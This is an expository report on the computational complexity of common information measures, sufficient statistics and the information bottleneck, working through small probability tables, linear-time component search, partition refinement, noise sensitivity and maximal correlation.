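# How hard it is to compute common information and optimal abstractions

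## What are these quantities, and what does it mean to compute them?

Information theorists use "common information" for several measures of what two random variables share. Gács and Körner defined the first in 1973 and Wyner the second in 1975 (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014) added a third, the common entropy, in *Exact Common Information*. The minimal sufficient statistic, from classical statistics, and the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, are closely related. Both describe the best summary of the information one variable contains about another.

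These quantities have short definitions but are hard to compute, and for a long time nobody knew whether the difficulty lay in the problems themselves or only in the known algorithms. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) shows that, assuming P ≠ NP, the problems themselves are hard for Wyner's common information and the common entropy. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) shows the same for the bottleneck.

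Engineers want these quantities to find how many bits two receivers must have in common, and statisticians want them to find how far they can compress data without losing the information that matters. In causal inference, common entropy measures how simple a hidden cause of a correlation could be. People who ask whether two agents must end up with the same concepts need some quantity of this kind to define "the same", and natural latents are one proposal.

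### Entropy, mutual information and a small table

Let X and Y be random variables with finitely many values. The entropy of X is the average number of bits that an optimal code needs to describe it:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has none. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

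I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Finally, X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable W when, for every value w that can occur,

P(x,y | w) = P(x | w) · P(y | w).

Someone who knows W then learns nothing more about Y from seeing X. Karakasis and Saad illustrate this with two microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. The recordings resemble each other only because of the voice, and they are independent given the voice.

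The example throughout is a single probability table, a joint distribution written out with one entry for each pair of values. It comes from an appendix to Bruno and Vaccaro's paper on common information.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each row sums to 1/2, so X is a fair coin and H(X) = 1 bit. With probability 2/3, Y is y₁ or y₂, and X is still a fair coin. With probability 1/3, Y is y₃ or y₄, which determines X. On average, then, 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about X remains after seeing Y, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 bit. The formula H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) gives the same value, since H(Y) = log₂3 + 1/3 and H(X,Y) = log₂6 = log₂3 + 1. In effect, Y is a copy of X sent through a channel that erases it with probability 2/3.

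### Three measures of what is shared

Gács and Körner took "shared" in the strictest sense. The common part of X and Y is the most informative variable V that one can compute exactly from X alone and also from Y alone, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information:

K = max H(V), over all V = f(X) = g(Y).

Karakasis and Saad describe two traffic cameras from different manufacturers, one of which labels a passing object "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". Either camera's label is enough to classify the object as a "light vehicle", and the common part is the finest labelling on which both cameras always agree. For a simpler example, let A, B and C be independent fair bits, with X = (A,B) and Y = (A,C). The common part is A, and K = 1 bit. In the small table, both values of X occur together with y₁, so any f and g that always agree must satisfy f(x₁) = g(y₁) = f(x₂).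 The common part is therefore a constant and K = 0, even though X and Y are dependent.

Wyner asked for an explanation of the dependence where Gács and Körner had asked for a piece that both sides hold. Call W a mediator if X and Y are conditionally independent given W. Wyner's common information is the least information that a mediator can carry about the pair:

J = min I(X,Y;W), over all mediators W.

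The speaker's voice is a mediator for the two recordings even though neither recording determines it exactly. J also arises in a coding problem. Suppose a transmitter describes a long run of X values to one receiver and the matching Y values to another, using a shared link that reaches both and a private link to each. The total traffic cannot fall below H(X,Y) bits per pair, and J is the smallest rate on the shared link that lets the total reach that minimum.

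The common entropy ranges over the same mediators but charges for them differently:

G = min H(W), over all mediators W.

For a given W, the two quantities differ by H(W | X,Y), the randomness left in W once both X and Y are known, which G counts and J does not. This matters because the best mediator for J may be noisy, meaning that X and Y together do not determine it. G applies to a single draw, in which Alice and Bob receive a common random message and then, without further contact, Alice produces X and Bob produces Y with exactly the right joint distribution. Kumar and colleagues showed that the shortest message has an expected length of at least G and less than G + 1 bits. Wyner's J is the corresponding rate per pair when Alice and Bob produce long runs of pairs and the error in their joint distribution only has to vanish as the runs grow.

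Unlike K, I(X;Y) and J, the common entropy G need not double for two independent copies of the pair. For a 2 × 2 table with three entries of 1/3 and a zero, Kumar and colleagues found G ≈ 0.918 bits. Separate mediators for two copies would have a total entropy of about 1.837 bits, but a single mediator for both, with probabilities 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 1/9, has an entropy of only about 1.753 bits.

The quantities always stand in the same order:

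K ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ J ≤ G ≤ min(H(X), H(Y)).

If V is a function of X and also of Y, then X and Y have at least H(V) bits of information about each other, which gives the first inequality. If W is a mediator, everything X reveals about Y passes through W, so W carries at least I(X;Y) bits about the pair, which gives the second. A variable never carries more information about anything than its own entropy, so J ≤ G. The last inequality holds because X and Y are each mediators, since a variable fixed to one value is independent of everything. For the small table, the values in the chain are 0, 1/3, about 0.918, 1 and 1.

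The first four quantities are equal when the common part is a mediator, as A is in the example with three bits. Karakasis and Saad describe the table in this case as one that can be reordered into separate blocks, with X and Y independent within each block. For every other table, K < I(X;Y) < J. So "the information two variables share" has no single value in general, and we have to ask separately how hard each candidate is to compute.

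### Two kinds of summary

A function s(X) is a sufficient statistic of X for Y if X and Y are conditionally independent given s(X), which means that s(X) keeps all the information X contains about Y. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest such function. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) formally defines it as a sufficient statistic that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It can be constructed directly by merging all values x that lead to the same conditional distribution P(Y | X = x), a method that *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) states in general form. The result is unique up to relabelling.

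The minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y can differ from that of Y for X. In the small table, the two rows differ, so the values of X don't merge and the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y is X itself. But y₁ and y₂ do merge, because both values of X are equally likely given either one. The resulting summary of Y has three values and about 1.25 bits of entropy, compared with 1.92 bits for Y, and it retains the full 1/3 bit of information about X.

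A minimal sufficient statistic is also a mediator, so G is at most its entropy. Kumar and colleagues point out that G can be strictly smaller, because a noisy description of X may need fewer bits than the smallest deterministic one that loses nothing.

The information bottleneck gives up the demand that nothing be lost. An encoder produces a summary T from X alone, possibly with some added randomness, and the problem is to find

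IB(R) = max I(Y;T), subject to I(X;T) ≤ R.

Here R is a limit on how much information T may keep about X, and the value is the most information T can then give about Y. As R grows, this optimum rises to I(X;Y) and then stays flat. A second version replaces the limit with a penalty β per bit and maximises I(Y;T) − β I(X;T). When Y is a copy of X that gets erased with probability ε, the optimum in the first version is (1 − ε)R for every R up to H(X), a formula that Bruno and Vaccaro list among the few exact solutions. The small table is the case ε = 2/3, where each bit kept about X gives a third of a bit about Y. In the second version, it is then optimal to keep all of X if β is below 1/3 and nothing if β is above 1/3.

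### What counts as computing them

A computational problem consists of a set of allowed inputs and a required output for each. In the basic setting, the input is a probability table of rational numbers, and the bottleneck problem also takes a rational budget R. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is usually considered tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable otherwise.

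Computing one of these quantities can mean finding its value or finding a variable W that attains it. Finding W is more demanding, because anyone with an optimal W can calculate I(X,Y;W) or H(W) to any reasonable precision. For J, the search space is finite-dimensional, because it is enough to consider mediators with at most as many values as the table has entries. But the space is not convex, because averaging two distributions under which X and Y are independent generally gives one under which they are dependent. A method that improves W step by step can therefore get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

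The values are usually irrational because they involve logarithms, and no algorithm can print an irrational number in full. Complexity theorists therefore ask a yes-or-no question, whether J ≤ θ for a given table and rational threshold θ. An algorithm for the exact value would answer this question, so if the question is hard, computing the value is hard too. One can also ask for an approximation. An algorithm has additive error ε if its output v always satisfies |v − J| ≤ ε, measured in bits. Even if exact values are hard to compute, a good approximation may be easy, so it matters how large an error a hardness proof rules out.

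The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those where a proposed solution is easy to check, whether or not it is easy to find. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a glance to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example closer to this report's topic. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and nobody knows a way to do this that is significantly faster than trying every group of that size. Such a group is called a clique, and deciding whether a network contains a clique of a given size is a standard hard problem in NP.

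A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. To show that the bottleneck is hard, Bruno and Vaccaro give a polynomial-time procedure that turns any network and any number k into a probability table, a budget and a threshold, such that the optimum reaches the threshold exactly when the network contains a clique of size k. A fast algorithm for the bottleneck would therefore give a fast algorithm for the clique problem, and so for every problem in NP, since all of them can be rewritten as clique problems. A problem that is at least as hard as every problem in NP is called NP-hard, and it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Rewriting the bottleneck as a clique problem would not show that the bottleneck is hard, because easy problems can also be rewritten as hard ones.

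All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but which was still unproved on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warm-up to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

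NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that no fast algorithm is right on every table. Most tables, or the ones statisticians meet, may still be easy. For example, the small table is an input to three NP-hard problems, yet every quantity in this section has a closed formula for it. The proofs also don't identify which features make a table hard. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether J and G stay hard when every entry is within a constant factor of the average, a condition that excludes tables mixing ordinary probabilities with zeros or very small ones. Worst-case results still deserve some weight in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, worst-case complexity is in many circumstances the more reliable measure of difficulty. Average-case complexity depends on an assumption about which inputs will occur, and no such assumption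 is standard for probability tables.

### Three ways to supply the distribution

So far the input has been a full table, and "fast" has meant fast relative to the number of entries. This convention makes it easiest for an algorithm to count as fast. If X and Y are each a 16 × 16 black-and-white image, the table has 2⁵¹² entries, so an algorithm that reads each entry once counts as fast but will never finish in practice.

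Distributions of that size are instead given by a succinct description, meaning a small circuit, network or program that generates them. Polynomial time then means polynomial in the length of this description, which is far shorter than the table, so fast algorithms for tables do not carry over. Hardness results for tables do carry over, because a full table is easy to convert into a program of about the same length.

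In most applications only samples are available, not the table or the program. This adds a statistical difficulty to the computational one, because a crude estimate of K from samples can be far off. Suppose X and Y are independent and each takes a million values with equal probability, so K = 0. Among a thousand sampled pairs, hardly any value will appear twice. In the table of observed frequencies, each x then goes with a single y, so the two variables seem to determine each other and the estimate of K is nearly 10 bits. Karakasis and Saad warn of the same effect in methods that learn f and g from data. If the class of allowed functions is rich enough, the learned functions can agree on the training samples even when the views have nothing in common.

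## Which of these quantities can be computed quickly from a full table?

Entropy and mutual information are sums with one term per entry, so a single pass over the table is enough to compute them. The common part and the minimal sufficient statistic are also quick to compute. Their definitions range over all functions of X and Y, and the number of functions grows exponentially with the number of values, but an algorithm can construct the best function directly instead of searching for it.

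### The common part is a connected component

The table can be represented as a graph with a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and a line between x and y whenever P(x,y) > 0. Two dots belong to the same connected component if a path of lines joins them. The common part of X and Y is the label of the component that contains the observed pair.

To see why, suppose that V = f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1. If a line joins x and y, the pair (x,y) has positive probability, so f(x) = g(y). A path x – y₁ – x₁ – y₂ therefore gives f(x) = g(y₁) = f(x₁) = g(y₂). V has a single value on each component, so it is a function of the component label. The label is itself a valid choice of V, because x or y alone determines the component. No function of a variable has more entropy than the variable, so the label attains the maximum in the definition of K.

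Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023) give this argument in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, along with an algorithm. They trace the common part to a 1953 paper by Shannon, who did not make its construction explicit. Their algorithm is a depth-first search. It starts at any row, moves to every column where that row has a positive entry, then to every row where one of those columns has a positive entry, and so on, marking each row and column on arrival. When nothing new is within reach, the component is complete and the search restarts from an unmarked row. The algorithm looks at each entry once, so its running time is linear in the size of the table. If the components have total probabilities m₁, …, m_k, then

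K = −Σ mᵢ log₂ mᵢ.

The mᵢ are exact fractions, and only the logarithms at the end need rounding.

Here is a 4 × 4 table in which the components are not obvious at first sight:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₄ | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |

From x₁ the search reaches y₂ and y₄, then reaches x₃ from y₄ and stops. This component has mass 3/4. The search restarts at x₂ and finds y₁, y₃ and x₄, which form a component with x₂ of mass 1/4. So K is the entropy of a 3/4–1/4 split, about 0.811 bits. If we list the rows in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ and the columns in the order y₂, y₄, y₁, y₃, the positive entries form two blocks on the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. The mutual information is exactly 1 bit, about 0.189 bits more than K. The difference comes from inside the larger block, where y₂ is possible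 given x₁ but not given x₃.

In the small table from the introduction, y₁ joins the two rows into a single component, so K = 0. Any positive entry between two blocks, however small, joins them, which makes K very sensitive to noise.

The method extends to more than two variables. Karakasis and Saad describe a recursion that finds the common part of the first two variables, then the common part of that result and the third variable, and so on. Each step is another component search on a two-variable table.

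Finding the components also helps with J and G. Given a value w of a mediator, X and Y are independent, so every x that is possible under w occurs together with every y that is possible under w. All of these values then lie in one component, which means that W determines the common part V. Kumar and colleagues use this fact to prove that

G(X;Y) = H(V) + Σ P(v) · G(X;Y | V = v),

and the same reasoning gives the corresponding formula for J. In the 4 × 4 table, X and Y are independent within the smaller block, which therefore adds nothing. The larger block is the 2 × 2 table with three equal entries, for which G ≈ 0.918. The total is 0.811 + 3/4 × 0.918 = 1.5 bits. A table with many blocks breaks up into many smaller problems in this way, but a table without zeros is a single block and gets no simpler.

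### Merging equal rows

Finding the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y takes on the order of N log r steps for a table with N entries and r rows. The method is to divide each row by its total, which gives P(Y | X = x), sort the rows in dictionary order, and merge identical neighbours.

This grouping is sufficient because P(Y | X = x) depends on x only through the group that x belongs to. It is minimal because no sufficient statistic can merge values of x from different groups. If s is sufficient and s(x) = s(x′), then x and x′ give the same distribution of Y, so they are in the same group.

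In the small table, as the introduction noted, the two rows stay apart and the first two columns merge. That leaves a smaller table:

| | y₁ or y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

In the merged table, Y is a copy of a fair bit, erased with probability p = 2/3. Kumar and colleagues list closed formulas for such a pair: J = 1 if p ≤ 1/2 and J = h(p) if p > 1/2, while G = min{1, h(p) + 1 − p}. Here h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 2/3, J ≈ 0.918 and G = 1, as in the introduction. But the formulas apply to the merged table and carry over to the original only if merging leaves J and G unchanged.

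### Why merging is a safe first step

Let X′ = s(X) be a sufficient statistic of X for Y, and let Y′ = t(Y) be a sufficient statistic of Y for X. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* proves that replacing (X,Y) with (X′,Y′) does not change K, J, or the information bottleneck value IB(R) for any limit R. Tyagi's *Common Information and Secret Key Capacity* (2013) had already shown this for many common information quantities, and Kumar and colleagues had proved it for G.

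The case of K is easy to check from the graph, because two columns with the same conditional distribution have positive entries in the same rows and so were already in the same component before the merger. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) states that, as a consequence, the common part is a function of the minimal sufficient statistic.

For J, take any mediator W of X and Y. Build a new variable W′ that looks only at X′ and Y′ and takes a random value from the distribution of W given that pair. As *Separable Computation of Information Measures* shows, W′ is still a mediator, and

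I(X,Y;W′) = I(X,Y;W) − I(X,Y;W | X′,Y′).

So W′ never carries more information than W, and ignoring the detail that merging removes loses nothing. Conversely, any mediator of X′ and Y′ also works for X and Y, because the detail in X beyond X′ is random noise unrelated to Y, and likewise for Y. The bottleneck proof is similar, with an encoder that uses only X′.

One pass over the rows and one over the columns is enough, in either order, because merging rows does not change which columns are equal. A table with a million rows but only ten distinct conditional distributions shrinks to ten rows. The passes also give a quick test of whether K, I(X;Y), J and G are all equal. When they are, X and Y are independent within every component, so merging reduces each component to a single cell. In the 4 × 4 table, the smaller block merges into one cell but the larger one does not, so K < I(X;Y).

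However, merging does not help when all the rows differ and all the columns differ, because the table stays the same. Tables estimated from samples are usually like this, even when the true rows are equal. Merging rows that are only nearly equal is a different and harder problem.

A single matrix computation can also give both objects. The singular value decomposition writes the ratio P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) as a sum of products σᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(y), with weights σᵢ between 0 and 1. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* shows that the functions fᵢ with weight exactly 1 together give the common part, and that those with any positive weight give a minimal sufficient statistic. For the 4 × 4 table, the weights are 1, 1, 1/2 and 0, and the two 1s correspond to the two components. However, numerical routines round the weights, which can make a weight just below 1 indistinguishable from 1. The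 graph search avoids this problem because it only checks which entries are zero.

### Merging the states of a process

Similar questions arise for systems that change over time, such as Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lumping merges states so that the merged system is again a Markov chain. A partition of the states into blocks is valid if any two states in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block. The user supplies an initial partition separating states that must stay distinct, and the task is to find the coarsest valid partition that respects it. Without the initial partition, the answer would always be a single block containing every state, which is useless.

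Consider a machine that runs in states a, b and c and is broken in state d:

| from \ to | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The definition here is circular, because whether two states can merge depends on which other states merge. Comparing rows once is therefore not enough. For example, we can merge states a and b even though their rows differ, because the rows differ only in how they divide probability between a and b.

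Partition refinement avoids the circularity by starting with a coarse partition and splitting blocks only when necessary. The initial partition separates running from broken, {a,b,c} and {d}. The algorithm picks a block as a "splitter" and compares the probabilities of moving into it from states that share a block. For the splitter {d}, these are 1/4 from a, 1/4 from b and 1/2 from c, so the algorithm separates c from a and b. States a and b both move to c with probability 0, to d with probability 1/4 and into {a,b} with probability 3/4, so they stay together and the final partition is {a,b}, {c}, {d}. This is the coarsest valid partition because each split separates only states that any valid partition must separate. With n states, there are at most n − 1 splits.

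Valmari and Franceschinis (2010), in *Simple O(m log n) time Markov chain lumping*, do this in on the order of n + m log n steps for a chain with n states and m transitions. When a block that has already been used as a splitter breaks up, their algorithm skips the largest piece, because the probability of moving into it can be found by subtracting the probabilities for the other pieces from the probability for the old block. Each piece the algorithm uses is at most half the size of the old block, so a state can take part in only about log₂ n splitters, which gives the logarithm in the time bound. If the old block is still waiting to be used as a splitter, the algorithm has to use all the pieces. Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders had reached the same time bound in 2003 with a more complicated algorithm, but their description omitted this exception, and Valmari and Franceschinis show by example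 that programs written directly from that description sometimes return wrong partitions.

In a Markov decision process, an agent also chooses an action at each step, and the action affects the probabilities and the reward. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapts partition refinement to this case, producing a smaller process that can be used to solve the original one. The corresponding equivalence between states is called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action available in one has a counterpart in the other that leads to each class of states with the same probability. *An Efficient Algorithm to Determine Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2018) treats a general version in which the same action may lead to several alternative distributions. With n states, m action transitions, d distributions and a total of q positive probabilities in those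 distributions, its algorithm takes on the order of (m + q) log d + q log n steps. On some systems of about 100,000 states, it ran 10,000 times faster than an algorithm from 2000.

These running times are close to the best possible for partition refinement. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) constructs non-random transition systems on which every partition-refinement algorithm needs on the order of (n + m) log n steps. Other techniques can be faster in special cases. For example, there is a linear-time algorithm for systems where each state has exactly one successor.

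Row merging is the simplest case of the same procedure. If each x is a state that moves to y with probability P(y | x), and each y has its own block, one round of splitting produces the minimal sufficient statistic. Programs that verify random systems, such as the model checker Storm, use bisimulation to shrink a chain before analysing it. This reduction preserves the probability of every property that linear temporal logic can express. However, *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) notes that realistic chains often have too few exactly bisimilar states for the reduction to help.

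### Why these problems are easy

All of these algorithms test exact conditions, such as whether an entry is zero or two probabilities are equal, and the result of each test determines the next step. Equality also divides rows or states into groups in only one way. Near-equality can allow several groupings, because a can be close to b and b close to c while a and c are far apart. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) found in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that testing exact equivalence of decision processes takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest nearly equivalent process is NP-hard.

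Exactness alone does not make a problem quick to solve, though. *Minimal and Canonical Quotients for Simulation Equivalences* (Costa Martins and Willemse, 2026) studies weak simulation equivalence, under which two systems are equivalent if each can imitate the other's visible steps. This condition is also exact, and the paper gives a procedure that constructs a unique representative for each class of equivalent systems. Finding the smallest system in a class is still NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

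Each problem in this section also has one solution that is best in every respect, so solving it never requires giving up one kind of detail to keep another. Every variable that both sides can compute is a function of the common part, and the minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every sufficient statistic.

Mediators have no such best solution. In the small table, X and Y are both mediators, so a mediator that was a function of every other mediator would be computable from X alone and from Y alone. It would then be a function of the common part, which is constant here, and a constant is not a mediator because X and Y are dependent. An algorithm for J or G therefore has to compare mediators that keep different information. That alone doesn't make J and G hard to compute, since linear programming also involves comparing competing options and has polynomial-time algorithms.

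## What happens to the common part when there is a little noise?

Any positive entry between two blocks joins them, however small. The table below has two blocks and one such entry, of mass ε. The other eight positive entries are each u = (1 − ε)/8, so the table sums to 1.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | u | u | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | u | u | ε | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | u | u |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | u | u |

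At ε = 0, this is the introduction's example with three fair bits, X = (A,B) and Y = (A,C). The common part is the block, and K = I(X;Y) = 1 bit. For any ε > 0, the extra entry joins x₂ to y₃, so the graph has a single component and K = 0. Mutual information barely changes and is still 0.992 bits at ε = 0.001. With k equal blocks, k − 1 tiny entries are enough to reduce K from log₂ k bits to zero.

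A small enough change to a table can make K jump down but not up, because it leaves every positive entry positive and so can join components but not separate them. The jump still limits the linear-time search from the previous section. If we know the entries only to a fixed number of digits, no algorithm can tell whether K is 1 or 0 here. Banerjee (2014) points out in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* that a measure of redundant information that other researchers had built on K is therefore zero for most distributions of interest.

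Unlike K, Wyner's J always changes little when the table changes little. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) shows that J is uniformly continuous. In the noisy table, let W name the block as before, but take a third value when the pair is (x₂,y₃). This W is a mediator with probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and its entropy is 1.010 bits. J and G therefore both lie between 0.992 and 1.010. Continuity does not make J easy to compute, but an approximate table does determine it approximately. Natural latents, which must be redunds as well as mediators, can fail under small mixtures much as K does.

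### More copies do not bring it back

Alice and Bob cannot average the noise out by using many samples. Suppose Alice sees n independent values of X, Bob sees the matching values of Y, and each computes a function of all n values. Gács and Körner asked how many bits per pair the two can agree on if the probability of disagreement must vanish as n grows. The answer is K, the same as for exact agreement on a single pair. According to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), the rate stays at K even if the disagreement probability is allowed to be any fixed number below 1. Block labels, for instance, fail because mismatches accumulate. At ε = 0.001, ten labels in a row all match with probability 0.99, but ten thousand almost never all match.

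Witsenhausen strengthened this in 1975. If X and Y have no common part, then Alice and Bob cannot extract even one common random bit in total, as *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (2015) explains. His proof uses the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation,

ρ = max E[f(X) g(Y)],

where f and g range over real-valued functions with mean 0 and variance 1. Finding it takes no search over functions, because ρ is the second-largest weight in the singular value decomposition from the previous section. These weights are the singular values of the matrix M(x,y) = P(x,y)/√(P(x)P(y)), and the largest is always 1 and belongs to the constant functions. Standard routines find ρ to any desired precision in polynomial time.

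For the noisy table, let t = ε/(2u + ε), the probability of y₃ given x₂. Rows x₃ and x₄ are equal, as are columns y₁ and y₂, and merging them leaves the nonzero singular values unchanged. M becomes:

| | y₁ or y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | √((1 − t)/2) | t | 0 |
| x₃ or x₄ | 0 | √((1 − t)/2) | 1/√2 |

The squares of the entries sum to 2 − t + t², which is also the sum of the squared singular values. The determinant is t/2, which is their product. Since one singular value is 1, the other two are

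(√(1 + t²) + 1 − t)/2 and (√(1 + t²) − 1 + t)/2.

Without noise, the singular values of the full table are 1, 1, 0 and 0. At ε = 0.001 they are 1, 0.998, 0.002 and 0. So ρ, the second singular value, falls only from 1 to 0.998, while K drops to 0.

Now take n copies. The matrix for n independent pairs is the n-fold tensor product of M, and its singular values are the products of n singular values of M, one from each copy. The largest product is 1, and the next largest is ρ · 1 · … · 1 = ρ. More copies therefore leave the maximal correlation exactly where it was. If Alice and Bob each output a fair bit, written as ±1, then E[fg] = 1 − 2 P(f ≠ g), and this cannot exceed ρ. Hence

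P(f ≠ g) ≥ (1 − ρ)/2

for every n. In the noisy table the floor is 0.000995. Alice and Bob almost reach it with one pair, simply by reporting their blocks, which differ with probability 0.001. There is a similar floor for real-valued functions. An identity in *Separable Computation of Information Measures* implies that if f and g have mean 0 and variance 1, their mean squared difference is at least 2(1 − ρ).

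### What maximal correlation leaves out

ρ equals 1 exactly when K > 0, as Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016) note in *Maximum Entropy Functions*. But ρ says nothing about how large the common part is. Suppose that X and Y both take a special value with probability δ and are otherwise independent. The special value is a component of its own, so ρ = 1 for every δ > 0, even though K is only 0.011 bits at δ = 0.001. This example also shows that ρ has a discontinuity of its own. As δ shrinks, K goes smoothly to zero while ρ stays at 1, and then at δ = 0 it drops to 0.

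A value of ρ below 1 also doesn't determine how closely Alice and Bob can agree. Witsenhausen showed that the best correlation between two fair bits, with any number of copies, lies between 1 − 2 arccos(ρ)/π and ρ. The 2 × 2 table with three entries of 1/3 has ρ = 1/2, so the bounds are 1/3 and 1/2. Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan (2016) state in *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* that a single copy of this table gives a correlation of at most 1/4, even with private randomness, whereas many copies give 1/3. So extra copies can improve approximate agreement, although they never increase K. Whether this table can yield a correlation of 0.49 was still open in 2017.

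### Tolerating a little disagreement

The block label in the noisy table is worth having, and a more forgiving definition should find it. The most direct one maximises H(f(X)) over all pairs f, g that disagree with probability at most some tolerance. In terms of the graph, we may delete entries of small total mass so that the rest splits into components with high entropy. A tolerance of 0.001 recovers the label here, with essentially the full bit of entropy.

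Salamatian and colleagues measure disagreement in bits instead. Their maximum entropy functions solve

max H(f(X)), subject to H(f(X) | g(Y)) ≤ b.

Since g may be the identity, the constraint amounts to H(f(X) | Y) ≤ b, and only f has to be found. The motivation is compression, where two encoders that hold X and Y can send a shared label once instead of twice. When their labels differ, a helper that sees both sends a correction. In the noisy table, the correction takes h(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits per pair, while sending the label once saves about 1 bit.

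The block label has H(f(X) | Y) ≈ 0.0094, which is within a budget of b = 0.01. Any function that splits a block has H(f(X) | Y) of about half a bit or more, so the label is optimal at that budget. A version with a penalty maximises H(f(X)) − λ H(f(X) | g(Y)). Its solution is the block label for any λ between roughly 1 and 106. For larger λ, the solution is a constant, which is the exact common part. A large enough λ always gives the Gács–Körner solution.

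Salamatian and colleagues call this problem hard in general, but give no reduction. They relate its two-valued version to graph conductance, the problem of cutting a graph into two sizeable pieces by removing edges of little total weight. For two-valued functions, there is a short reduction that works even without noise. Suppose a table's only positive entries are on the diagonal, with masses proportional to given whole numbers. If f and g are two-valued and always agree, they sort the numbers into two groups, and H(f(X)) = 1 exactly when the groups have equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Its hardness depends on the numbers having many digits, so this argument doesn't rule out fast algorithms for tables whose entries have few digits.

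The heuristic in the paper uses the singular vectors that belong to ρ. Each assigns a number to every x or every y, and the algorithm sets f and g to 1 above some threshold and to −1 below it. In the noisy table the numbers are positive on one block and negative on the other, so a threshold of zero finds the blocks. Cheeger's inequality, from spectral graph theory, gives this approach a guarantee if we rescale the vectors by the square roots of the marginal probabilities and try every threshold. Some threshold then produces a split with

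P(f ≠ g) ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) · m,

where m is the sum of P(f = 1) and P(g = 1), or of P(f = −1) and P(g = −1) if that is smaller. (The paper has ρ² in the corresponding eigenvalue, but its own matrix gives ρ.) The guarantee is loose. At ρ = 0.998 it allows a disagreement of up to 6%, against the 0.1% that the blocks achieve. It also covers only two-way splits and does not bound the entropy, because a tiny piece may satisfy it.

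Banerjee discusses another relaxation, assisted common information, in which a genie who sees both variables sends hints until the two sides can agree. The least help needed is the minimum over variables Q of

I(Y;Q | X) + I(X;Q | Y) + I(X;Y | Q).

It is zero exactly when K = I(X;Y). Banerjee expects it to be much harder to compute than K, though without a proof.

### Simulating one distribution from another

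Agreement on a bit is a special case of non-interactive simulation. Alice and Bob receive as many independent pairs from a source distribution as they like and, without communicating, try to produce outputs that follow a given target distribution. K is the rate when the target is a shared fair bit, and J is the rate when the source is a shared fair bit. For a target that is a pair of correlated Gaussian variables, Witsenhausen showed that simulation is possible exactly when the target's correlation is at most ρ, so a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it is possible.

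For other targets it was not clear that any algorithm could decide the question. One can test all strategies that use n pairs, but if they all fail, n + 1 pairs might succeed. What is needed is a computable bound on how many pairs are worth trying. Ghazi and colleagues found one for targets with two outcomes on each side. Their algorithm tells targets that some strategy simulates to within error δ from targets that every strategy misses by more than 8δ, and its running time is at most

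exp exp poly(1/δ, 1/(1 − ρ), log(1/α)),

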